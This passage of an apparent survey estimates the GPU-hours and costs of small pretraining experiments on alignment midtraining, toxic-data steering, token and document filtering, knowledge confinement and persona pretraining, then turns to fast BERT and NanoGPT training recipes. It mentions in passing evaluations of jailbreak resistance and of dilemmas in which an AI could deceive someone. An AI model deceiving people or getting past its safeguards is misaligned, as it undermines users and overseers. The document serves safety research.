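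On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In realistic conversations, the two kinds of text had mostly similar effects, and both models trained on them did at least as well as the unchanged one. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures may matter more than whether the AI in the text behaves well. It adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

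Other teams have used different documents, with mixed results. Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on text discussing the written rules for their behaviour, then finetuned them to follow those rules. This substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agent tasks. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work by Kutasov and colleagues in which the benefits of similar documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh (*Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026) found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

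OpenAI doesn't report GPU-hours, but its midtraining must have been short, since it used 340 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Tice and colleagues used for finetuning alone. Reinforcement learning probably took far more computing time, because the model has to generate long answers before it can learn from them. A team that shortens pretraining may therefore need to use much of the computing time it saves on post-training, to find out whether the effect lasts.

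## Mid-priced studies: models of up to 2 billion parameters on shorter runs

Training an existing model a little further saves the most computing time, but it can't show what happens when text is missing from the start. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 trained models from scratch and saved time by using smaller models, less text or both. Their runs took from under one GPU-hour to about 790, compared with 20,000 for a full run by Tice and colleagues.

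### Twelve runs to find the right amount of toxic text

Developers often remove toxic text from their training data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether keeping some of it makes a model easier to make less toxic afterwards. The team trained models with the open OLMo-1B design on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 text stayed the same, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each of the six levels, using different random seeds.

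Without steering, the models generally became more toxic as the 4chan share rose. The team then steered them with inference-time intervention, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity during text generation. Toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means a larger drop in general ability.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
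|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The fairest comparison is between models with a similar loss. In the last two rows, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts. Stronger steering lowered its scores to 2.6 and 7.1 but raised the loss to 3.23. Training on pairs of better and worse answers provides better evidence. After this training, the 10% model scored 27 and 13, compared with 39 and 30 for the C4 model, at almost the same loss.

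Li and colleagues report that each run finished within 12 hours on 16 H100s. That is at most 192 H100-hours per run and 2,300 for all twelve, which would cost $6,200 to $11,100 at the rental prices assumed earlier. For a billion parameters and an average of 23 billion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 97 reference H100-hours per run. But the paper describes a model with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, which would have only about 350 million parameters and need about 34 reference H100-hours per run. Because the model's size is unclear, it is safer to plan with the reported limit of 192 H100-hours.

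Li and colleagues spent their computing time on testing six levels of toxic text with two seeds rather than on training stronger models. Their models scored only 31% to 33% on MMLU, not far above guessing. They say the best share of toxic text they found, 10%, is specific to their small models and datasets, and they advise developers to find the best share for their own.

### A whole series for less than its largest member

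Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether a filter works better if it removes single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Medical knowledge is scattered widely, and their classifier found at least one medical token in 77% of documents. A document filter removed 18% of documents, but about half of the tokens it discarded weren't medical.

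The study compared two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal does the same but also replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. The study also included document filtering and an unfiltered baseline, for a total of four training versions, each run at six model sizes.

Rathi and Radford trained every model on the compute-optimal amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They don't report GPU-hours, but a run of this kind takes 120N^2 FLOPs:

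| Parameters | Tokens | FLOPs | Reference H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 1.2 billion | 4.5 × 10^17 | 0.3 |
| 113 million | 2.3 billion | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.1 |
| 224 million | 4.5 billion | 6.0 × 10^18 | 4.2 |
| 521 million | 10.4 billion | 3.3 × 10^19 | 23 |
| 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 1.3 × 10^20 | 89 |
| 1.82 billion | 36.3 billion | 4.0 × 10^20 | 278 |

The five smaller models together take 118 hours, or 42% of the time for the largest, and the four smallest together take a tenth. Computing time grows with the square of the model's size, so a model half as large takes a quarter of the time, and one a quarter as large takes a sixteenth. In a series where each model is twice as large as the one before, all the smaller models together take at most a third as long as the largest.

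Training all 24 models would take about 1,600 reference H100-hours and cost $4,300 to $7,600. The team used two H200s for models of up to 521 million parameters and eight for the larger ones. At the reference rate, the largest model would take about 35 hours to train on eight chips.

The side experiments used models of at most 521 million parameters, which kept their computing time low. For example, the team trained a separate series of models for each of six classifiers to test whether a more accurate classifier makes a better filter. Training all six series takes about 170 hours, less than training one of the largest models. The team also searched for learning rates on narrow models, using μP, a method that makes the best learning rate carry over to wider models. This avoids most of the computing time that the sweeps took in the 2023 study of human feedback.

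The final classifier combines two 224-million-parameter models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. It was more accurate than ModernBERT-Large, the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, scoring 0.89 against 0.81 on a measure that combines missed tokens and false alarms. Running it over the largest model's text takes about 23 reference H100-hours, or 8% of that model's training time. Every version can use the same labels.

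With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The 1/7,000 figure is rough because the smallest model in the series used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute. The comparison therefore relies on extrapolation, unless the baseline also included the 13-million-parameter model listed among the paper's settings.

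Tests of medical knowledge support the same conclusion. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. Smaller models couldn't be tested this way because even the unfiltered ones had too little medical knowledge. In early trials on ordinary web pages, even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly, so the team switched to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. Getting a usable baseline from a richer source of text takes much less computing time than getting one from a larger model.

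On medical text, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew. But larger filtered models needed less finetuning, relative to their pretraining, to catch up with the unfiltered baseline. Resistance to relearning fell even faster with size in models treated with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. At the largest size, relearning medicine took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective in still larger models, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. They call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. In models of up to 521 million parameters, they also found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

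### Confining knowledge to parameters that can be removed

Any dangerous text that a filter misses becomes ordinary training data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make such mistakes less harmful by setting aside a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and deleting that part after training.

In the main experiment, the subject was biology, the text was English Wikipedia and the model had 254 million parameters. In each layer, the team set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the network that follows attention. Training then depended on an article's label:

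- **Biology:** The article changes only the parameters set aside for biology.
- **A random 10% of the other articles:** The model reads these with the biology parameters switched off, so that it learns to work without them.
- **Everything else:** The article can change any parameter, as in ordinary training.

Some articles in the last group contain unlabelled biology. In a smaller experiment, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the parameters set aside for that subject, which helps explain why the method tolerates labelling errors.

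After the deletion, the model's loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 1% of the compute. The equivalent was 5% for a light filter that removed only biology articles, and 4% for a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The new method kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did, but less than the light filter. It also made learning general knowledge about 5% less efficient. It resisted relearning no better than the stricter filter, since both models needed about 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered one.

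The paper doesn't report hardware or hours. The listed steps and batch size give 5.1 billion tokens, or about 1.4 passes over the text, so one run takes:

6 × 2.54 × 10^8 × 5.1 × 10^9 ≈ 7.7 × 10^18 FLOPs

Each run takes about 5.4 reference H100-hours. The team tested the method, each of the two filters, and an unfiltered baseline, and averaged three runs of each. The 12 runs total about 65 hours, or $180 to $310. The actual hours were probably several times higher, as with other models this small.

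For experiments with many conditions, the team used even smaller models of 8 to 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The team tried to remove knowledge of Spanish, and deliberately mislabelled different shares of the Spanish text. The largest of these runs takes about 0.6 reference H100-hours including padding, so a hundred runs of that size would take about 60. Researchers can therefore vary both missed examples and false alarms, which would be impractical at a billion parameters.

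The method could also save a training run, because researchers can test the same model before and after deleting the knowledge. But with the standard version, the model learned biology poorly even before the deletion, reaching a loss that an ordinary model reaches with 15% of the compute. A looser version raised this to 70%, but the biology knowledge left after the deletion was then equivalent to 12% of the compute, compared with 1% for the standard version. A study that needs a strong unfiltered baseline would still have to train one separately.

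Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, not evidence about models with billions of parameters. Less of the mislabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the model in larger models, but they measured this only up to 64 million parameters. Their models were also too small for tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP, so almost all of the evidence comes from measuring loss.

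### What the 1.7-billion-parameter models missed

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides the clearest evidence of what a smaller run can miss, because the team repeated its main comparison at a larger scale. The researchers, most of them at the Swiss university EPFL, wrote a constitution of 35 articles on values such as honesty and autonomy. A language model then added first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, to about 10% of the training documents, using the constitution to judge what each document described.

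The team compared five versions: ordinary text, text with harmful documents filtered out, comments throughout training, comments only in a final stage, and both. The smaller models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, a sixth of the 600 billion that locuslab lists for SafeLM. Such a run takes 1.02 × 10^21 FLOPs by the 6ND estimate, or about 720 reference H100-hours. The team reports 790 GH200-hours, about 10% more.

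Only three versions needed a complete run. The two versions with comments in a final stage branched from existing runs before the learning rate began to fall, and each took about 220 extra hours. The larger models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, which takes 6,300 hours per run.

| Part of the study | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Three complete runs | 2,370 | 18,900 |
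| Two final stages | 440 | 3,800 |
| Seven ablations | 5,530 | – |
| Training total (GH200-hours) | 8,340 | 22,700 |
| Writing one set of comments (GH200-hours) | 2,631 | 13,012 |

At the smaller scale, writing the comments took more than three times as long as training a model. The team also repeated this step for some of the ablations. If all four ablations that changed the comments' wording or position needed a new set, writing comments took about 13,000 hours in total, more than the training. Finding the harmful documents by running SafeLM's classifier over a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens took just 579 hours, partly because the team scored repeated documents only once.

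Comments throughout training helped much more at the larger scale on moral dilemmas in which an AI could take a risky action, such as deceiving someone. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with comments throughout training did about 4 points better than those with comments only at the end, and about 2 points better than those with none. At the larger scale, the advantages were 19 and 18 points. A team that tested only the smaller models would have concluded that starting early made little difference on this test.

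Other results changed less. The advantage of starting early grew from 7 to 14 points on the hardest questions about the constitution but stayed about the same on the full set. At both scales, comments at the end worked at least as well as an early start for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

The team concludes that small experiments may underestimate the benefits of alignment pretraining, but doesn't know whether the trend continues in frontier models. Model size, the amount of text and the number of comments all increased together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The team also seems to have used only one seed for each version.

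The seven ablations tested changes such as writing the comments in the third person or placing them at the end of a document. They were run only at the scale where the main versions scored almost the same on the dilemmas, so they are a poor guide to which kind of comment would work best on that test in a larger model.

Other teams can reuse some of this training. For example, dlab-spp released a checkpoint for every 5,000 steps of its filtered 1.7-billion-parameter model's training. Continuing from step 45,000, just before the learning rate starts to fall, would take about 90 GPU-hours, but it couldn't exactly reproduce the original run because the release doesn't include the optimizer states.

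### Choosing between tokens, model size and conditions

The studies made different sacrifices to keep their main comparisons affordable:

| Study | Main comparison | GPU-hours | What the team gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 6 levels, 2 seeds, about 1 billion parameters | At most 2,300 (reported) | Tokens and general ability |
| Rathi and Radford | 4 versions at 6 sizes, up to 1.8 billion parameters | 1,600 (estimate) | Tokens, repeated seeds and tests of real hazards |
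| Shilov and colleagues | 4 versions, 3 seeds, 254 million parameters | 65 (estimate) | Model size and tests beyond loss |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, smaller scale | 5 versions, 1.7 billion parameters | 2,800 (reported) | Repeated seeds and a clear result on dilemmas |

The total computation for R runs is 6NDR. With a fixed amount of computing, halving the text allows twice as many runs, and halving both the text and the model's size allows four times as many. For example, 1,600 reference H100-hours are enough to train two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, five of Rathi and Radford's largest models, about 70 of their 521-million-parameter models, or nearly 300 of Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models.

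The best way to divide that budget depends on the test. Loss on a chosen subject can be measured at any model size, so a study of filtering can use small models and put the saved computing time into more filters and seeds. Exam questions and moral dilemmas need a model that can understand them, so it makes sense to train the unaltered baseline first and check that it scores well above guessing before training the other versions. Even if it does, an effect can still be too small to see at that size. The most direct way to find out is to train the two most important versions again at a larger size.

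## Training BERT on one server or one GPU in a day

The studies described so far chose a model and a body of text, then found the computing time to train it. Two teams instead looked for the best language model they could train from scratch in 24 hours on fixed hardware. Izsak, Berchansky and Levy (2021), in *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget*, used one server with eight GPUs. Geiping and Goldstein (2023), in *Cramming*, used a single GPU. Both teams' models scored within two points of the original BERT on a standard test.

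BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every token in an encoder can draw on every other token in the text, before or after it. During training, the software hides about 15% of the tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. GPT-style models are decoders, which predict each token from only the text before it. BERT-base, the standard version of BERT, has 110 million parameters, and Google trained it for four days on 16 of its TPU chips.

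The test, GLUE, has eight language tasks. For each one, researchers finetune a copy of the model on labelled examples and score it on new ones. The tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). Geiping and Goldstein found that a BERT model with no pretraining still gets 80% of the film reviews right and averages 45.5 out of 100 across the tasks, so only average points above 45.5 reflect what pretraining adds.

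### Eight older GPUs for a day

Izsak and colleagues used eight Titan V cards with 12 gigabytes of memory each, and estimated the cost of a run at $50 to $100 in 2021 cloud prices. They kept BERT's training text, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and changed almost everything else:

- They cut the text into pieces of at most 128 tokens. Google had done this for 90% of BERT's training and used 512 tokens for the rest. Short pieces need less padding (filler tokens that bring every text in a batch to the same length) and leave memory for a larger model.
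- They trained the 340-million-parameter BERT-large, although they only hoped to match BERT-base. Earlier research had found that larger models usually do better in the same training time.
- They dropped BERT's second training task, predicting whether one passage follows another, which later work had found unhelpful.
- They used the DeepSpeed training software, computed output scores only for the hidden tokens and merged small operations into larger ones. The last two changes and a faster normalisation step saved about 1.75 of the 24 hours.
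- They hid the tokens in ten copies of the text beforehand and loaded everything into the server's main memory, so the GPUs never waited for a disk.

Google's published code would have needed nearly six days on this server to train BERT-base and 26 days to train BERT-large. Faster software cut the time for BERT-large to about eight days, and larger batches cut it to two and a half. The team still had to train for much less than the original amount, which made the learning-rate schedule important.

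The learning rate normally rises during a short warm-up, then falls to zero by the planned end of training. If a team copies a nine-day schedule but stops after one day, the rate is still high and the model has not converged. Izsak and colleagues stopped every run after one day and compared schedules that would reach zero after one, three and nine days. The one-day schedule was clearly best. Their best model, 24hBERT, reached a loss of 1.717, while the default settings for BERT-base and BERT-large gave 2.050 and 2.318 in the same time.

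On GLUE, 24hBERT averaged 81.1, compared with 81.5 for BERT-base and 83.0 for the fully trained BERT-large. 24hBERT could not handle reading-comprehension tests without extra steps, because its training texts were no longer than 128 tokens.

The 24hBERT recipe saved little arithmetic. Google's run processed about 43 billion tokens, which takes 2.8 × 10^19 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, or 20 reference H100-hours. 24hBERT processed about 12 billion tokens with a model three times as large, which takes 17 reference H100-hours. The savings came mostly from using the chips more fully. Based on the peak speeds that Geiping and Goldstein list, MFU was about 4% for Google's run and 29% for 24hBERT.

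Finding the recipe took far longer than a day. The team tested 108 combinations of batch size, learning rate, warm-up and schedule length. It dropped hopeless runs after three hours and the worse half of the rest after twelve hours. If the first cut removed only the 27 combinations without a warm-up, the search took about 64 days of server time, or $3,200 to $6,400 at the team's own prices. Similarly, for *SqueezeBERT* (2020), a project to design a faster encoder, renting the hardware would have cost about $2,880 for one training run and about $100,000 for the whole project.

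Later users can skip the search for settings if the same settings still work on different text. Izsak and colleagues tested this once, by training on French Wikipedia without retuning. The model scored 78.5% on a French test, compared with 79.1% for an established French model trained on the same text.

### One GPU for a day

Geiping and Goldstein turned the idea into a challenge in which a team has 24 hours to train a transformer of any size on one GPU, using any raw text. The team may not use existing models, so it can't train on a larger model's outputs or filter the text with a pretrained classifier. The 24 hours don't include downloading and preparing text or finetuning. The finetuning for GLUE must be brief and use the same settings for every task.

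They tried three cards: the RTX 2080 Ti (a gaming card from 2018) and the A4000 and A6000 (workstation cards from 2020). Even the A6000 could perform only about 13 × 10^18 operations in a day at peak speed, less than a sixth of what the 2021 server could.

A smaller model seems the obvious choice for such a small budget. But when the team trained many shapes of transformer for one day each, most of them ended with nearly the same loss. These are some of the results on the A4000:

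| Layers | Tokens per second | Loss after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 161,000 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 89,000 | 1.84 |
| 12 | 59,000 | 1.85 |
| 24 | 30,000 | 1.97 |

The four-layer model processed more than five times as much text as the 24-layer model, but it learned less from each token, and the two effects nearly cancelled. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same pattern in much larger runs, where the number of parameters predicted how much a model learned per token, while depth, width and number of attention heads hardly mattered. The pattern has limits, since a tiny version of BERT processed a million tokens per second and still finished at a loss of 3.51, and the BERT-large design that worked on eight GPUs reached only 2.37 on one.

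Changing the model's shape therefore helps little, but speeding up each training step without removing many parameters does help, because the model reads more text in the same time and learns as much from each token as before. Geiping and Goldstein removed the bias terms (small constants added after each matrix multiplication) and an extra layer before the output. They also moved the normalisation step to the start of each layer, which did not improve the loss by itself but kept training stable at a much higher learning rate.

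Changing the learning-rate schedule lowered the loss by more than the gap between the best and worst models in the table. With minimal changes to BERT's training settings, the loss after a day was 2.03. A higher learning rate brought it to 1.99, and a triangular schedule, with a long rise and a quick fall to zero at the 24-hour mark, brought it to 1.84. The team also increased the batch size gradually during training and raised the share of hidden tokens to 25%. They turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model to prevent overfitting, because a model that reads every text only once has little chance to overfit.

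The last changes were to the training text. The team moved from Wikipedia and books to the Pile, dropped passages that needed unusually many tokens for their length, such as leftover web code, and put texts with short sentences first. Cleaning the web collection C4 raised the average GLUE score from 75.9 to 79.3, and sorting the cleaned Pile raised it from 79.3 to 80.1. These averages may overstate the benefit, because more than 90% of the first gain and practically all of the second came from CoLA, a grammar task whose scores swing widely with small changes in finetuning. Sorting made almost no difference on two of the other collections and slightly lowered the score on C4.

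To see which changes mattered, the team undid one group at a time on the A6000. Going back to the original text lowered the score by 1.8 points, undoing nearly all the architecture changes lowered it by 2.1, and undoing nearly all the training changes lowered it by 2.4. The three groups were about equally important, and the architecture and training changes depended on each other. With all of BERT's original training settings, the score fell to 50.5.

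The final results compare three recipes on each card:

| GPU | Tokens read by the crammed model | BERT's recipe, stopped after a day | Recipe of Izsak and colleagues | Crammed BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 4.3 billion | 54.8 | 69.7 | 79.2 |
| A4000 | 4.5 billion | 54.9 | 58.3 | 79.2 |
| A6000 | 8.7 billion | 54.8 | 73.6 | 80.4 |

The fully trained BERT-base scored 81.0 under the same finetuning rules. Excluding CoLA, both this model and the A6000 model averaged 84.0. The 2021 recipe did badly mainly because its large model was built for eight GPUs, and some of its finetuning runs failed on the two smaller cards.

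More computing time raised the score modestly. In an earlier version of the paper, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) ran the recipe for two days on eight A6000s, 16 times the usual computing time, and the score rose from 78.6 to 79.8. It rose to 80.6 when they removed a limit on the size of each update.

Researchers in other fields have since taken up the challenge. In *Cramming Protein Language Model Training in 24 GPU Hours*, Frey and colleagues (2024) trained a 67-million-parameter model of protein sequences in a day. It predicted the effects of mutations about as well as a model that took over 15,000 times as many GPU-hours to train.

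### What an encoder costs now

*MosaicBERT* (Portes et al., 2023) measured how long a model takes to reach a given score instead of fixing the training time. Its 137-million-parameter encoder reached 79.6 on GLUE in 1.13 hours on eight A100s, which is about nine GPU-hours and cost about $20. It reached 83.4 in 5.27 hours, for about $105. An ordinary BERT-base with the same text and data loading took 11.5 hours to reach 83.2, which MosaicBERT passed in 4.6 hours.

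Most of the speedup came from using the hardware more efficiently. A faster attention routine moves less data in and out of memory, and "unpadding" joins the texts in a batch end to end so that most of the model doesn't process padding. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) rose from 10% for the ordinary BERT to 40%.

GLUE scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. Izsak and colleagues and Portes and colleagues both finetuned on the large MNLI set before the smaller sentence-pair tasks, which the cramming rules forbid. This matters most on RTE, where BERT-base scores 58.8 under the cramming rules and 76.5 in Izsak and colleagues' 2021 paper. MosaicBERT's average GLUE score of 79.6 in nine GPU-hours is therefore somewhat less impressive than the same score would be under the cramming rules.

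Recent recipes aim for quality and use far more text. *NeoBERT* (2025) reports 6,000 H100-hours on one server. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a 152-million-parameter encoder on 2 trillion tokens, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The last column of the table is estimated with the 6ND rule. Most of the token counts are also estimates, calculated from the reported steps or speeds. The UltraBERT figure excludes the teacher.

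| Model | Reported chip-hours | Tokens | Reference H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 2018 | 1,536 (TPU) | 43 billion | 20 |
| 24hBERT, 2021 | 192 (Titan V) | 12 billion | 17 |
| Crammed BERT, 2023 | 24 (A6000) | 8.7 billion | 4 |
| MosaicBERT at 79.6, 2023 | 9 (A100) | 4.5 billion | 2.6 |
| NeoBERT, 2025 | 6,000 (H100) | 2.1 trillion | 2,000 |
| UltraBERT, 2026 | Not given | 2 trillion | 1,300 |

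Training on the extra text improves results but takes much more computation. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, MosaicBERT scores 85.4 on GLUE and the small UltraBERT scores 89.5. MosaicBERT reached the same 85.4 in its own paper with a run of 178,000 steps on short texts, which takes about 54 reference H100-hours. Training the small UltraBERT took at least 24 times as much computation. Park and colleagues also found that encoders stop improving on finetuned tasks after 1 to 2 trillion tokens, even though the loss continues to fall.

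Small runs are still very cheap. *NE-BERT* (2026) trained an encoder for nine languages of northeast India in about 17 hours on one A40, a data-centre GPU from 2020, for a total of $7.31.

### What an encoder can test

An encoder such as BERT can't be used to study what a model says or does. It learns to fill gaps in existing text using the words on both sides, and isn't trained to continue a text from its last word. It can't answer a question in its own words, so it can't deceive a user, refuse a request or swear. None of the main results in the studies of toxicity, refusals or misaligned choices could have come from an encoder.

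Encoders are useful as classifiers. *Deep Ignorance* used one to find text about hazardous biology, and a research group that needs a filter for an unusual subject or language could train its own encoder in a day. Finetuning an existing encoder takes even less compute and will usually work better.

An encoder can also show how filtering changes a model's internal representations. A team could pretrain one encoder on ordinary text and another on text without a certain subject, then test how well each sorts passages about that subject. With five seeds for each version, the ten crammed runs take 240 hours on an A6000. That is about 40 reference H100-hours, or $110 to $190 at the rental prices assumed earlier. None of the larger filtering studies had the budget for that many repeats.

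Heavy finetuning can hide differences between pretrained models. Geiping and Goldstein suggest that large finetuning sets reduce the gaps between their models and the full BERT. A better test would freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on its activations, as Sam and colleagues did with their decoder models, or use very few labelled examples.

At this scale, filtering the data can take more computation than training the model. Running ModernBERT-Large, the *Deep Ignorance* classifier, over all 8.7 billion tokens takes about 20% more arithmetic than training a crammed model on them. The cramming rules would forbid such a filter, and they also exclude data preparation from the 24 hours, so the filtering time wouldn't count. A safety study that uses these rules should allow the filter and count the time it takes.

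Because BERT is an encoder, even a clear result would be only preliminary evidence about decoders. Park and colleagues compared their 1.3-billion-parameter encoder with a 1.7-billion-parameter decoder on multiple-choice questions. After instruction training, the encoder stopped benefiting from more pretraining text, while the decoder continued to improve.

### Which methods work for decoders

Some of these savings depend on hiding tokens, so they don't work for a decoder, which predicts every token. A decoder has no share of hidden tokens to tune and can't skip most of the output scores. Teams that train small GPT-style models can still use the schedule, the packing of texts and the order of the data, because these don't depend on the training task.

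A learning-rate schedule that ends when the training budget runs out is the easiest to adopt, because it adds no computing time. Branching several models from one run is harder, however, because further training would have to raise the learning rate again. A triangular schedule has no long flat stretch to branch from, so a team that plans to share a run between models should hold the rate steady and lower it only near the end.

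A modest mismatch between the schedule's length and the training time may do little harm, at least on GLUE. Portes and colleagues trained the same models with a short schedule and with one 2.5 times as long, and the scores were mostly the same at equal training times. But Izsak and colleagues got clearly worse results from schedules three and nine times too long.

Sequence packing fills each training sequence with pieces of several documents, which avoids computation on padding. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) reports that its packing fills more than 99% of the available space, and that packing, a faster attention routine and other changes together roughly doubled training speed. Packing also makes comparisons between models trained on different data fairer. With padding, a model whose data includes many short refusal dialogues would process fewer real tokens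 per step than one trained on ordinary web pages.

Sorting the data is the least convincing of the three. The gains in *Cramming* were inconsistent, and the order can interfere with what a safety study measures. For example, if the team put short sentences first, short dialogues about well-behaved AI would all come near the start of training. Sam and colleagues found that the timing of safety text can change the results, so a study should spread the altered text evenly through training unless it is testing timing.

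### Why equal hours can mislead

A fixed time limit suits these papers because someone choosing between two architectures for a one-day run wants the better model at the end of the day, and the comparison should count a faster architecture's advantage of training on more text. The choice of measure can reverse the result. Portes and colleagues found that models trained on longer texts scored higher when compared by training steps, but models trained on the shortest texts mostly scored higher when compared by hours.

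In a study that changes the training data, differences in training speed can confound the results. Suppose a team trains one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data for 24 hours each, and filtering during training slows the first by a fifth. The unfiltered model trains on 8.7 billion tokens and the filtered one on only 7 billion. If the filtered model then does worse on every topic, the team can't tell whether the filter or the smaller number of tokens is responsible. A slow disk, a busier server or a different GPU would have the same effect. In *Cramming*, the model trained on an A6000 saw twice as many tokens as the one trained on a 2080 Ti and scored 1.2 points higher, a larger difference than all but one of the individual data-cleaning steps produced.

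Giving each model the same training time makes for a fair comparison only if they all run at the same speed. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) trained French encoders on different selections of text for 483 H100-hours each. Since the models had the same design, they should have read similar amounts. But the upper reference, a model trained on the full collection, took 1,775 H100-hours. Its lead could come from the extra training as well as the extra text.

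Training each model for the same number of passes over its data is no better when the collections differ in size. *Losing My Composure* (2026) trained a separate encoder on the writing of each historical period, with ten passes over each collection. One model trained for about 50 hours on 102 million tokens, and another for about two hours on 7 million. Differences between these models reflect the amount of training as well as the period.

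Fixing the number of tokens is safer. The Latvian team trained three designs on 100 billion tokens each, explicitly for a fair comparison. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), a study of Icelandic encoders, matched models by tokens per parameter. An earlier Icelandic comparison had varied the vocabulary, data, model size and training length together, so it could not show which one mattered.

A team can still plan around a 24-hour limit. It can time each version for a few minutes, calculate how many tokens the slowest would process in a day, and train every version on that many tokens, with a schedule that ends at that count. The faster runs then finish early.

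Filtering also shrinks the collection, so a filtered model may have to train on some documents more than once to see the same number of tokens as an unfiltered one, as in the *Deep Ignorance* study. A one-day run can avoid this because it uses only a few billion tokens, and public web collections hold hundreds of billions.

Finally, the team should measure loss on the same held-out text for every version. Training loss partly depends on how predictable the training text is, so a model trained on simple, repetitive pages can have a lower loss without having learned more. Geiping and Goldstein used training loss to compare architectures and schedules, but judged every change to the data by its effect on GLUE tasks.

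## Training small GPT-style models quickly and cheaply

Studying the text a model generates requires a decoder model. The fastest public recipes for training small decoders come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest whose entrants have cut the time to train a model about as good as the smallest GPT-2 from 45 minutes on eight H100s in May 2024 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026. Safety researchers can use only part of that speedup, because much of it comes from training on less text.

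### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started the contest. Entrants use eight H100s to train a language model until its average loss is 3.28 or lower on held-out pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text (Jordan, 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 27. The target comes from OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. His code needed 10 billion tokens and 45 minutes to reach it.

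Entrants may change the model, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), the batch size and the length of the texts, but not the stream of training or validation tokens. Because results vary by chance between identical runs, entrants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss meets the target. The measured time excludes a warm-up on dummy data and compiling the code, which takes around five minutes the first time.

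The record training time in the NanoGPT speedrun reached three minutes in January 2025 and stayed near there until July. It then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026 it stood at 1.43 minutes, and METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had counted 77 records from 36 contributors. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a cut in training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7.

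### Where the speedup came from

These are some of the largest single steps, plus the first use of 8-bit arithmetic:

| Change | Time before | Time after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate, new encoding of token positions | 45 min | 31.4 min | 30% |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 21% |
| Changes to layers and their starting values | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 32% |
| Extra connections between layers, limits on output scores | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 24% |
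| Attention with FlexAttention | 7.2 min | 5.0 min | 30% |
| 8-bit arithmetic in the output layer, learning-rate change | 3.4 min | 3.1 min | 8% |
| Bundle of changes in 2026, including more 8-bit arithmetic | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 41% |
| N-gram hints | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 83% |

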